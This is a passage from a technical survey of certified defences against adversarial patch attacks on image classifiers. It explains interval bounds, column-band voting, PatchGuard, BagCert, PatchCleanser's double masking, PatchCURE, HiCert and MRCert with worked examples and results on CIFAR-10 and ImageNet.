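Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval bounds against faint noise, and Chiang and colleagues adapted the method to patches. They start with one patch location. Each pixel value under the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, because the attacker may choose anything in that range, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. The computer then works through the network, finding the lowest and highest value that each unit could take given the intervals in the layer before. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, it tracks each interval's centre c and radius r:

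new centre = W · c + b

new radius = |W| · r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Most networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The computer applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as long as two forward passes.

The final interval bounds give each class a lowest and a highest possible score. If the true class's lowest score is higher than the highest score of every other class, no patch at that location can change the prediction. The image gets a certificate only if it passes this check at every location, which means 784 checks for a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

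Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, whose true class is "stop", and a patch that covers one pixel. A network with a single layer computes

stop = 3x₁ + 2x₂

yield = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

| Patch on | Stop | Yield | Stop minus yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pixel | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Pixel 1 | 1.2 to 4.2 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Pixel 2 | 2.7 to 4.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

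With the patch on pixel 2, "stop" scores at least 2.7 and "yield" at most 2.4, so the image passes. With the patch on pixel 1, the check fails because the lower bound for "stop" is 1.2 and the upper bound for "yield" is 2.1. But no patch can produce both scores, since pixel 1 would have to be black for the first and white for the second. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by merging the comparison into the last layer and bounding the difference between the two scores directly. With the patch on pixel 1, that difference, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, is at least 0.1, so the image gets its certificate.

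### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Merging fixes the problem only in the last layer. In every earlier layer, the method stores a separate interval for each unit and does not record which values can occur together. Suppose u and v each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes their sum and difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer again takes a sum and a difference, its first output is (u + v) + (u − v) = 2u, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it treats the two inputs as independent. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the computed range is −1,024 to 1,024.

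*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that in untrained linear networks, interval bounds loosen exponentially with depth and also loosen as the layers get wider. In its example of a two-layer ReLU network, the rival class's score minus the true class's score never rises above −0.3, so no attack can succeed. But the interval bound on that difference is 0.6, so the image gets no certificate.

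### Training on an upper bound instead of a lower one

The interval bounds of an ordinary network are usually too loose to certify anything useful, so Chiang and colleagues train on the bounds themselves. For each rival class i, they compute mᵢ, the smallest lead over that rival that the bounds allow at any location. They then put these leads into the usual cross-entropy loss:

certificate loss = ln( 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ) )

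No allowed patch can make a lead smaller than mᵢ, so this loss is at least as high as the loss under the worst patch. Adversarial training uses the loss on a patch that an attack has found, which cannot be higher than the worst. Therefore

loss on the found patch ≤ worst loss ≤ certificate loss

In the example from Mao and colleagues, the worst difference of −0.3 gives a loss of ln(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.55, and the interval bound of 0.6 gives 1.04. An attack that reached only −0.8 would give a loss of 0.37. Adversarial training would lower the attack's loss, possibly without changing the worst loss. Certificate training would lower the loss computed from the bound, which the worst loss cannot exceed, so bringing it close to zero would bring the worst loss close to zero too.

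An attack can fail on an image even when another allowed change would succeed. Gowal and colleagues added faint noise to a handwritten eight, using PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and a small network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network label the image as a two.

Certificate training has a different weakness, because it can lower its loss either by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, and tight bounds restrict the network. For a two-layer linear network, Mao and colleagues show that the bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them push the output in the same direction. The layers of sums and differences break this rule, because v raises the output along one path and lowers it by the same amount along the other. Networks trained on interval bounds nearly satisfy the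 rule, and Mao and colleagues argue that this is why they lose clean accuracy.

### What interval bounds achieved on CIFAR-10

With 5×5 patches anywhere in the image, a network with four convolutional layers reached 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% empirical robust accuracy and 24.9% certified accuracy. (Chiang and colleagues label these figures as averages over three networks, but their detailed results give the same clean and certified figures for this network alone. The average clean and certified accuracies are 33.5% and 22.0%.) True robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified and empirical figures, which are about 4 points apart, although the empirical figure comes from only 400 images and has a margin of error of about 4 points.

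The bounds had become fairly tight, and the main drawback was lower clean accuracy. Undefended networks of the same kind classified 66.5% of clean images correctly, about twice as many as the certified network, but their accuracy fell to 0.4% under attack. Watermarking achieved 15.6% against an attack that took it into account. Because 15.6% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack and the certified network's 24.9% is a lower bound, the certified network would remain more robust than watermarking even against stronger attacks.

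Checking all 784 locations for every training image is slow, so Chiang and colleagues also trained on small samples of locations. They drew some samples at random and chose others with a second network that predicts where the bounds will be worst. The first four rows below are averages over three small networks.

| Locations per training image | Clean | Certified | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
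| 1, random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10, random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10, predicted | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20, random, large network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |
| 20, predicted, large network | 47.6% | 29.6% | 23.8 |

When training uses only a sample of patch locations, the loss is no longer an upper bound over all locations, but the final certificates are still valid because they come from a check of every location. Sampling reduced training time enough to make a larger network practical, and that network gave the best result. Training it on all locations would have taken almost 15 days. Choosing the sample by predicting the worst locations hardly helped, and with the large network it did slightly worse than choosing at random.

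Chiang and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training. One of their two reasons is that adversarial training gives no guarantee, so a stronger attack could lower its accuracy further. They cite an attack that found 47% more adversarial examples than a gradient-based one. But they could still have reported an upper bound on the accuracy of adversarial training, as they did for watermarking.

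The other reason is that adversarial training on all possible patches would take even more computation than certificate training and was slightly beyond their computing budget. Running 25 PGD steps at all 784 locations would indeed take the equivalent of 58,800 forward passes per image, against about 1,600 to compute the interval bounds. But the missing comparison was still feasible, because adversarial training does not have to cover every location. Rao and colleagues used one random position per image, which takes the equivalent of about 75 forward passes, and Chiang and colleagues themselves sampled locations to make certificate training practical.

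They expected their method to be "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Even against noise of 1/255 per pixel value, Gowal and colleagues had certified only 6.1% of ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64.

### Counting votes from bands of columns

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, proposed a certificate that needs no bounds inside the network. They keep one vertical band of the image, s columns wide, and replace the rest with a value that no real pixel can have. A base classifier trained on such images labels the visible band, and each label counts as one vote. They repeat this with the band starting at each column in turn, wrapping around at the edge, so a 32×32 image gets 32 bands. The label with the most votes is the prediction.

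A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band. Suppose that it covers columns 11 to 15 and that bands are four columns wide. The first band to overlap it starts at column 8 and covers columns 8 to 11, and the last one starts at column 15. That makes eight bands. In general, the first overlapping band starts s − 1 columns before the patch, and the last starts at the patch's final column, so a patch p columns wide meets

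p + s − 1 bands

In the worst case, every one of these votes moves from the true label to the runner-up, and each move shrinks the lead by two. The image therefore has a certificate if

votes for the true label − votes for the runner-up > 2(p + s − 1)

For a 5×5 patch and four-column bands, the lead has to exceed 16.

| Votes, cat to dog | Lead | After the worst patch | Certificate for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
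| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | only if ties go to "cat" |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | no |

(Levine and Feizi settle ties by the order of the labels. They also let a band abstain or vote for several labels, but the rule stays the same, because each band still changes any label's count by at most one.)

Keeping a block of neighbouring pixels is less likely to include part of the patch than keeping the same number of pixels scattered at random, as an earlier defence did. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2×2 block. There are also few enough bands to try them all, whereas the earlier defence must estimate its vote shares from tens of thousands of random samples. Sampling the bands instead of trying them all lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 57% to 50%.

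On the CIFAR-10 test set, the method certified 57.6% of images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Compared with interval bounds, certified accuracy was 27 points higher and clean accuracy 36 points higher, and training took 2.5 hours instead of 15.4. The method also worked on full-size ImageNet images, though not well, with a certified accuracy of 13.9% against 42×42 patches and a clean accuracy of 44.6%. These images were 299×299 and the bands were 25 columns wide, so a patch meets 66 of the 299 bands and the leading class has to win by more than 132 votes.

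The certificate depends heavily on the patch's width. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about the same area as a 5×5 patch but meets 27 of the 32 bands, so no lead is big enough to certify the prediction. Keeping square blocks instead of bands avoids this weakness, but a 32×32 image then needs 1,024 votes instead of 32. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a later defence, raises the broader objection that assumptions about patch size and placement rule out some artefacts in medical images, which may be irregular or spread over several regions.

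### Networks with small receptive fields

A developer can also limit a patch's reach through the design of the network, and so get all the partial predictions from one forward pass. A convolutional network ends with a grid of local features, and the receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a small patch can influence most of the features. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, used a network called BagNet, which replaces many of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters and so cuts the receptive field to 17×17 pixels. Along each side of the grid, a patch p pixels wide then reaches at most

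(p + r − 1) / t features, rounded up

where r is the width of the receptive field and t is the distance in pixels between neighbouring features.

Small receptive fields alone are not enough to stop a patch, because an ordinary network averages its local scores and one very large score can outweigh all the others. For each class, PatchGuard removes the window with the highest total score and adds up the remaining scores. The window is as large as the area a patch can reach.

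Suppose an image has six local features and a patch can reach only one of them. The true class scores 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and a rival scores 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If an attacker raises the rival's first score to 100, PatchGuard removes it, and the remaining scores add up to 5. Raising it to 2 also leaves a total of 5, because PatchGuard then removes a 2. The rival's total cannot exceed the sum of its scores outside the patch, which is at most 6. The true class can lose the score under the patch and then its highest remaining score, which leaves at least 12. The image has a certificate because 12 is greater than 6.

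On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard with BagNet certified 47.3% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. An earlier defence with a similar network, which limited the size of each local score instead of removing a window, certified only 9.3%. Adding PatchGuard's masking to column bands gave 57.7%, barely more than the bands alone. PatchGuard compared better with the bands on ImageNet, where the BagNet version certified 26.0% of images against 2% patches. But the developer has to fix the window size in advance, and Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, point out that a model certifies nothing against patches larger than its window allows for.

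BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura (2021) proposed in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, goes back to counting votes. Each local feature gives every class a 0 or a 1, so no single feature can dominate. With a 7×7 receptive field, a 5×5 patch reaches 11 × 11 = 121 of the 1,024 features on a CIFAR-10 image. Training directly increases the correct class's lead in votes, up to a chosen margin. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

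Metzen and Yatsura also tighten the vote-counting rule. The simple rule assumes that every vote within the patch's reach belonged to the true label. In the 23 to 9 example, suppose the nine "dog" votes are spread evenly across the image. Any eight neighbouring bands then include at least two of them, so the patch can take at most six votes from "cat". The worst result is 17 to 15, so the image can be certified, which was not possible under the simple rule. Checking each patch location separately raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet, with no change to the network. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy, and running certification on all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds.

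Even the tighter rule is pessimistic, because it assumes that the attacker controls every vote the patch can reach. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their models, the patches usually flipped votes near the centre of that area, but votes at its edge were much harder to flip. Models with slightly larger receptive fields did better under attack than their certificates suggested. The model with the highest certified accuracy may therefore differ from the one with the highest empirical accuracy.

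### Vision transformers

The later gains came mostly from a better base classifier. Salman and colleagues used a vision transformer to label the column bands. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from all the tokens in every layer. This lets it combine information from distant parts of a band in a single layer. The developer can also drop the tokens for blanked-out squares to save time.

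To isolate the effect, they compared networks of similar size using the same bands, 19 columns wide. On ImageNet with 32×32 patches, switching from ResNet-50 to a small transformer raised certified accuracy from 18.3% to 31.6% and clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5%. It also cut the time to label 1,024 images from 150 seconds to 14. A larger transformer that used only every tenth band took 3.2 seconds and reached 36.9% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 without the defence takes 0.7 seconds.

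Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained the transformer in stages to handle narrow bands of an image. It first learned to reconstruct the image from 60% of it, then a smaller area from 30%, and finally the area around a single band.

The table compares the best models from each paper. The ImageNet patches cover about 2% of the image.

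| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Chiang and colleagues) | 47.8% | 30.3% | – | – |
| Column bands (Levine and Feizi) | 83.8% | 57.6% | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet (Xiang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| BagCert (Metzen and Yatsura) | 86% | 60% | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Bands with a transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 90.8% | 67.6% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
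| Bands with staged training (Chen and colleagues) | 93.5% | 76.4% | 78.6% | 41.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures in the last two rows are not directly comparable with the figures both papers list for older defences. The new figures are for 4×4 patches, while the older ones, taken from Xiang and colleagues, are for patches covering 2.4% of the image, which is 5×5. With four-column bands, a 4×4 patch overlaps seven bands instead of eight, so the required lead falls from 16 to 14. A safer comparison is between the transformer's 67.6% and the 59.0% certified by the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues tested themselves under the same conditions.

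Certification lowers the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ImageNet transformer by nearly 9 points, from 81.8% to 73.2%. They describe the lower figure as close to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which is 76.1%.

### Several labels, and images that already carry a patch

When a system shows the user several likely labels, a developer may only need to guarantee that the true one is among the first k. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, found that older vote-counting rules fail to certify some predictions that are safe in this sense. Suppose that "panda" has nine votes, "cat" four and "dog" four, and that a patch can change three of the panda votes, leaving "panda" with six. The older rules compare "panda" with one rival at a time. Either rival could reach seven, so these rules allow "panda" to fall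 to third place. But each rival needs two more votes to draw level, which makes four in total, and the attacker can change only three, so "panda" is sure to stay in the top two. With 96×96 patches, counting the votes that all the rivals need together gave certified accuracies of up to 57.3%, where PatchGuard's had dropped to zero.

The vote-counting rule also applies to an image that already carries a patch. If the lead on such an image is larger than 2(p + s − 1), the clean image would have received the same label, because the two images differ only inside one patch. That label may still be wrong, and this can't be checked when the system is in use because the true label is unknown. For defences that mask parts of the image instead of counting votes, *MRCert* (2026) describes its method as the first to give certified recovery for images already patched by an attacker.

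## Certificates from masking the image

Interval bounds, column bands and small receptive fields all restrict the classifier, which lowers its clean accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) changes the image instead. The defence blanks out a square of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the square in other places. If one of the squares covers the whole patch, the label for that masked image depends only on genuine pixels.

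The defender does not know where the patch is, and the attacker can influence every label produced while any of the patch is visible. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to find a label that the attacker could not have produced.

### A set of masks that covers every patch

The defence needs a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. One patch-sized mask at every possible position would work, but a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image would require 784 masks. Larger masks can be spaced further apart, so fewer are needed.

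Suppose that masks start every five columns. A patch starting at column 4 covers columns 4 to 8, so the mask that starts at column 0 has to reach column 8, which makes it nine pixels wide. A patch starting at column 5 falls under the next mask. In general, for a patch p pixels wide and masks s pixels apart,

mask width = p + s − 1

The developer chooses k, the number of masks along each side, and works out the spacing for an image n pixels wide:

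s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

With k = 6, this gives 28 / 6 ≈ 4.7, so the spacing is 5 and the masks are 9×9. The last mask starts at column 23 instead of 25, so that it ends at the edge of the image.

| Mask starts at column | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides patches that start at columns | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–24 | 23–27 |

These ranges include all 28 possible starting columns. The same spacing works for the rows, so the set has 6 × 6 = 36 masks. There are 36 ways to apply one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 ways to apply two different ones, making 666 masked versions of the image.

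A developer can trade the number of masks against their size:

| Masks per side | Mask size | Image hidden by one mask | Masks | Versions with one or two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18×18 | 31.6% | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 11×11 | 11.8% | 16 | 136 |
| 6 | 9×9 | 7.9% | 36 | 666 |
| 28 | 5×5 | 2.4% | 784 | 307,720 |

With few masks the defence is fast, but each mask hides so much that the classifier is more likely to make mistakes.

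### Double masking, step by step

The defence chooses a label as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and record the labels. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, leave that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 results match the label that the mask gave on its own, return that label.
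3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

On a clean photograph of a ship, the classifier will usually answer "ship" under every mask, and the defence stops after 36 predictions.

Now suppose an attacker adds a 5×5 patch at column 7 and row 12, which makes the classifier output "truck". Only the mask that starts at column 5 and row 10 hides the whole patch, and with this mask the label is "ship". One other mask gives "bird", and the remaining 34 give "truck".

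The "bird" label fails the test in step 2. Its mask leaves at least part of the patch showing, but adding the mask at column 5 and row 10 hides the patch completely, and the answer changes to "ship". The "ship" label passes because its mask already hides the patch, and each added mask only hides a little more of an ordinary ship. The defence returns "ship", although 34 of the 36 masks gave "truck".

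A weaker patch might produce "truck" under only six masks, leaving "ship" as the most common label. Each of the six "truck" predictions then fails in the same way as "bird" did, and the defence returns "ship" in step 3.

### The theorem and its proof

The example relied on the classifier still recognising the ship with any two masks in place. Xiang and colleagues turn this into a condition a developer can check. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every combination of one or two masks, double masking returns the correct label for that image no matter which allowed patch an attacker adds.

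To prove it, take any allowed patch and let M be a mask that hides it. With M in place, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. Every prediction that uses M, alone or with another mask, is therefore one of the 666 that the developer has already found to be correct. The defence can return a label in three ways:

- All the one-mask labels agree. One of them comes from M and is correct, so the shared label is correct.
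- A label passes the test in step 2. That label matched the result with every added mask, including M, and the result with M is correct.
- The defence falls back on the most common label. Suppose that this label were wrong. The label from M is correct, so it would differ from the most common one, and the defence would have tested it in step 2. Every two-mask prediction that includes M is correct, so M would have passed, and the defence would never have reached step 3. The most common label must therefore be correct.

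The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so a developer can use any classifier and replace it when a better one comes out. The proof also holds against an attacker who knows the weights, the masks and the procedure.

An image loses its certificate if even one of the 666 predictions is wrong. If each prediction were correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, only 0.999⁶⁶⁶ ≈ 51% of images would be certified. Real errors cluster, which can raise or lower that share. On German road signs, Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 classified 96.1% of clean images correctly but certified only 4.8%, because a few masks hide the symbol in the middle of the sign.

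The check can also fail because of a pair of masks that would never matter in an actual attack.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In results published in 2022, Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with 36 masks and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, with a square patch covering 2% of the image, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 0.9 percentage points below the 84.8% that the same transformer reached without the defence. PatchGuard, the best earlier defence in their comparison, reached 26.0% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser reached 98.7% clean accuracy and 89.1% certified accuracy.

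Certified accuracy depends a good deal on the classifier. With a ResNet instead of the transformer, it was 53.0% on ImageNet and 78.8% on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy fell by only 2.3 and 0.9 points respectively. The ResNet makes more mistakes than the transformer when two masks cover part of the image.

PatchCleanser still certified some images against very large patches. Against a 112×112 patch, a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 20.5%.

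*PatchCleanser* remained the standard for several years. In May 2025, *PatchDEMUX* still described it as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image, and used its double masking to build a defence for images with several labels. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, a version of PatchCleanser with better training certified 64.9% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

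### Reducing the number of forward passes

The 36 or more forward passes are the main practical drawback. On one graphics card, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image with 36 masks, or about 19 milliseconds per mask. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 images. BagCert, which needs only one forward pass, took 14 milliseconds. Column bands took 4,740 milliseconds.

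These times are for clean images, where the first round usually determines the label. An attacker who makes many masks disagree can force the defence to compute all 666 predictions, 18.5 times as many as on a typical clean image. The label may still be right, but it could arrive too late to be useful in a moving car.

Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that needs fewer predictions. When two masks give different labels, the defence applies both together and discards any mask whose label differs from the result. It repeats this until only one label is left. On a certified image, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because every prediction that combines it with another mask is correct. Each comparison discards a mask, so the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Certified accuracy is unchanged and clean accuracy is slightly lower.

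The masked predictions in the first round don't depend on one another, so a developer with several graphics cards can also run them in parallel. This reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

A more thorough solution is to avoid rerunning the whole network for each mask. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *PatchCURE* that many certified defences need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. They split the network in two. The early layers run once, on the unmasked image, and have small receptive fields, so the patch can corrupt only a limited block of their output features. The defence then applies double masking to these features and reruns only the later layers for each mask.

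With 36 masks and a network of 12 layers that each take the same time, masking the image means running 36 × 12 = 432 layers. If the split comes after the ninth layer, the first nine layers run only once, so the total is 9 + 36 × 3 = 117. Moving the split later saves more time, but more of the network then has small receptive fields, which lowers accuracy. Placing the split at the image gives PatchCleanser.

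The fastest versions of PatchCURE run at about the speed of an undefended transformer. At that speed, their clean and certified accuracies are 16 to 23 points higher than those of earlier defences. A developer can choose a split that fits the time available, which earlier defences did not allow.

### CertMask's higher figure

The highest recent certified accuracy comes from CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues published in November 2025. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches, with 84.5% clean accuracy, and 96.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 2.4% patches. CertMask uses a single round of masking, and its masks overlap so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

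I would not treat the 75.5% as a certified accuracy yet. The paper's four theorems establish how many masks are needed to cover every patch, but they don't prove that the voting rule then returns the right label, and an attacker may be able to defeat that rule. Suppose the classifier returns the correct label, "ship", under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides nearly all of it, but returns "truck" under every other mask. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "truck". This can happen even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask. Extra correct answers can't cause this failure in double masking, because that defence tests each disagreeing label separately.

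The saving in computation also depends on the settings. CertMask's cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, and PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square. But for a 32×32 patch and the 48×48 masks used on ImageNet, the paper's formula gives

(3 × 224 / 16) × (2 × 224 / 16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

That is more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs in the worst case and over 30 times the 36 it usually needs on a clean image.

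### Detecting a patch instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery. For certified detection, where the developer only needs an alert, one round of masking is enough. The simplest detector labels the whole image, labels it again under each mask, and raises an alert if any labels differ.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks. If a patch makes the label of the whole image wrong, the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that hides the patch. The two labels differ, so the detector raises an alert. Certified detection covers more images than certified recovery because it needs 36 correct predictions instead of 666.

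Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, was an early detector of this kind. When Xiang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with the same masks as PatchCleanser, its certified accuracy reached 74.3% at its most conservative setting. At a setting where both defences had clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%, but PatchCleanser's guarantee was stronger because it returns the correct label and never abstains. CrossCert, from 2024, combines the two approaches by comparing the outputs of different recovery defences to detect an attack. Its certified detection accuracy on ImageNet was 64.8%.

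The simple detector can't certify an image if even one mask leads to a wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* introduced HiCert in December 2025, which can certify some of these images by also using the classifier's confidence. HiCert raises an alert if the labels differ or if the confidence under any mask is below a threshold, such as 0.8. It certifies an image if every wrong label under a mask has confidence below the threshold.

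This works because, when a patch makes the label of the whole image wrong, the mask that hides the patch triggers an alert. If the label under that mask is correct, it triggers the alert by differing from the label of the whole image. If it is wrong, it triggers the alert because its confidence is below the threshold. The confidence was already below the threshold on the clean image, and the attacker cannot change it because the mask hides every pixel they control.

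With a high threshold, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the model classifies correctly, but also raises many false alerts. The table gives results on ImageNet with 32×32 patches for a classifier with 82.5% clean accuracy.

| Detector | Correct and certified | Correct clean images that trigger an alert | Correct, certified and no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
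| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

The middle column is a percentage of the correctly classified images, and the other two are percentages of all images. At a threshold of 1, HiCert would raise an alert on every image and so certify them all. For a system that has to act on its own, the last column matters most, and the simple detector does best on it.

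HiCert makes more sense where a missed attack would do serious harm and a person can check the alerts. At a threshold of 0.8, 97.5% of the clean images that triggered no alert were labelled correctly, compared with 91.3% for the simple detector. HiCert also stopped more real attacks. In the same study, attempts to evade the simple detector on ImageNet succeeded on more than a quarter of images at every patch size tested.

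Certified detection lets an attacker trigger alerts on purpose, and no threshold can fix this weakness. A patch on a stop sign may not make a car read it as another sign, but it may make the system abstain every time. Staff at a security checkpoint can inspect whoever triggers an alert, but a car without a human driver has nobody to take over, as Xiang and colleagues point out. HiCert's 82.0% and PatchCleanser's 62.1% measure different guarantees, so the higher figure is not an improvement.

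### Test images and new photographs

A PatchCleanser certificate applies to one clean image with a known label. The developer needs the label to check that all 666 predictions are correct, and the image has to be clean because the proof starts from predictions on genuine pixels. Once the system is in use, a new image, such as a photograph from a car's camera, has no label and may already contain a patch.

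Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual real-world images. Their 62.1% is an estimate of how the system will perform. If new photographs resemble the ImageNet test images, and an attacker adds one patch of the assumed size to each, the defence should label at least about 62% correctly, but the user can't tell from its output which ones.

A developer could try the same check on a new photograph, using the classifier's answer for the whole image in place of the true label. The photograph passes if all 666 masked predictions agree with that answer. This works for clean photographs, but *MRCert*, published in October 2026, proves that the check can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified image. Suppose the clean photograph passes with the label "ship", and a patch changes the classifier's answer to "truck". The classifier still answers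 "ship" when a mask hides the patch, so the predictions no longer all agree and the check fails. PatchCleanser would still return "ship", but it could not certify that answer.

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

MRCert certifies attacked photographs as well as clean ones. Like vote counting, it checks that the defence would return the same label for every image that differs from the photograph by one patch. For an attacked photograph, these images include the original scene without the attacker's patch.

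Some of those images carry two patches, the existing one and another elsewhere, so MRCert needs more masks than PatchCleanser. It chooses a label in four steps:

1. If the label of the whole image stays the same under every combination of one or two masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
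4. If all of this fails, return the label of the whole image.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if it stays the same when any three further masks are added. Labels from steps 3 and 4 get no certificate.

The three further masks in step 2 allow for a second patch. The first mask hides the patch already in the photograph. If an attacker added another, one further mask would hide it, and the defence would return the label in step 3 only if that label stayed the same under two more masks.

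A developer can estimate in advance how often this will work. If the classifier labels a clean test image correctly under every combination of up to four masks, MRCert will return the correct label with a certificate for that image and for every attacked version of it. *MRCert* defines round-trip certified accuracy as the share of test images that pass this check. PatchCleanser needs the same condition to withstand two patches, because it uses two masks to hide them and two more to test the result.

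Thirty-six masks give 66,711 combinations of up to four, about 100 times the 666 combinations of one or two. MRCert keeps the computation manageable by using PatchCURE's split network. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE and with a recent vote-counting defence.

| Defence | Patch | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
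|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote counting | 16×16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16×16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
| MRCert | 16×16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Vote counting | 32×32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| MRCert | 32×32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking defences and has the best round-trip figures, but with 32×32 patches these are below one image in six. It certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE because its certificates require the classifier to classify the image correctly under three masks instead of two.

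*MRCert* also reports a test on 500 attacked ImageNet images. Among those where a 32×32 patch had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8%, while PatchCURE did so for none. But MRCert labelled only 49.0% of the attacked images correctly, with or without a certificate, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. A developer who only wants as many correct labels as possible would do better with PatchCURE. MRCert is useful when the system can treat certified and uncertified answers differently, for example by slowing a car down when there is no certificate.

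As with vote counting, a certified label can still be wrong. If the defence would misclassify a ship as a truck without a patch, it can certify the label "truck".

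## Training a classifier so that it can be certified

PatchCleanser's proof works with any classifier, but it certifies an image only if the classifier labels all 666 masked versions correctly. An ordinary classifier often fails this check because it was not trained on masked images. Developers of masking defences therefore train their classifiers too, but they hide parts of the training images instead of adding adversarial patches. The classifier only has to learn to label images correctly when pixels are missing, and the proof then guarantees robustness to patches.

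### Random Cutout

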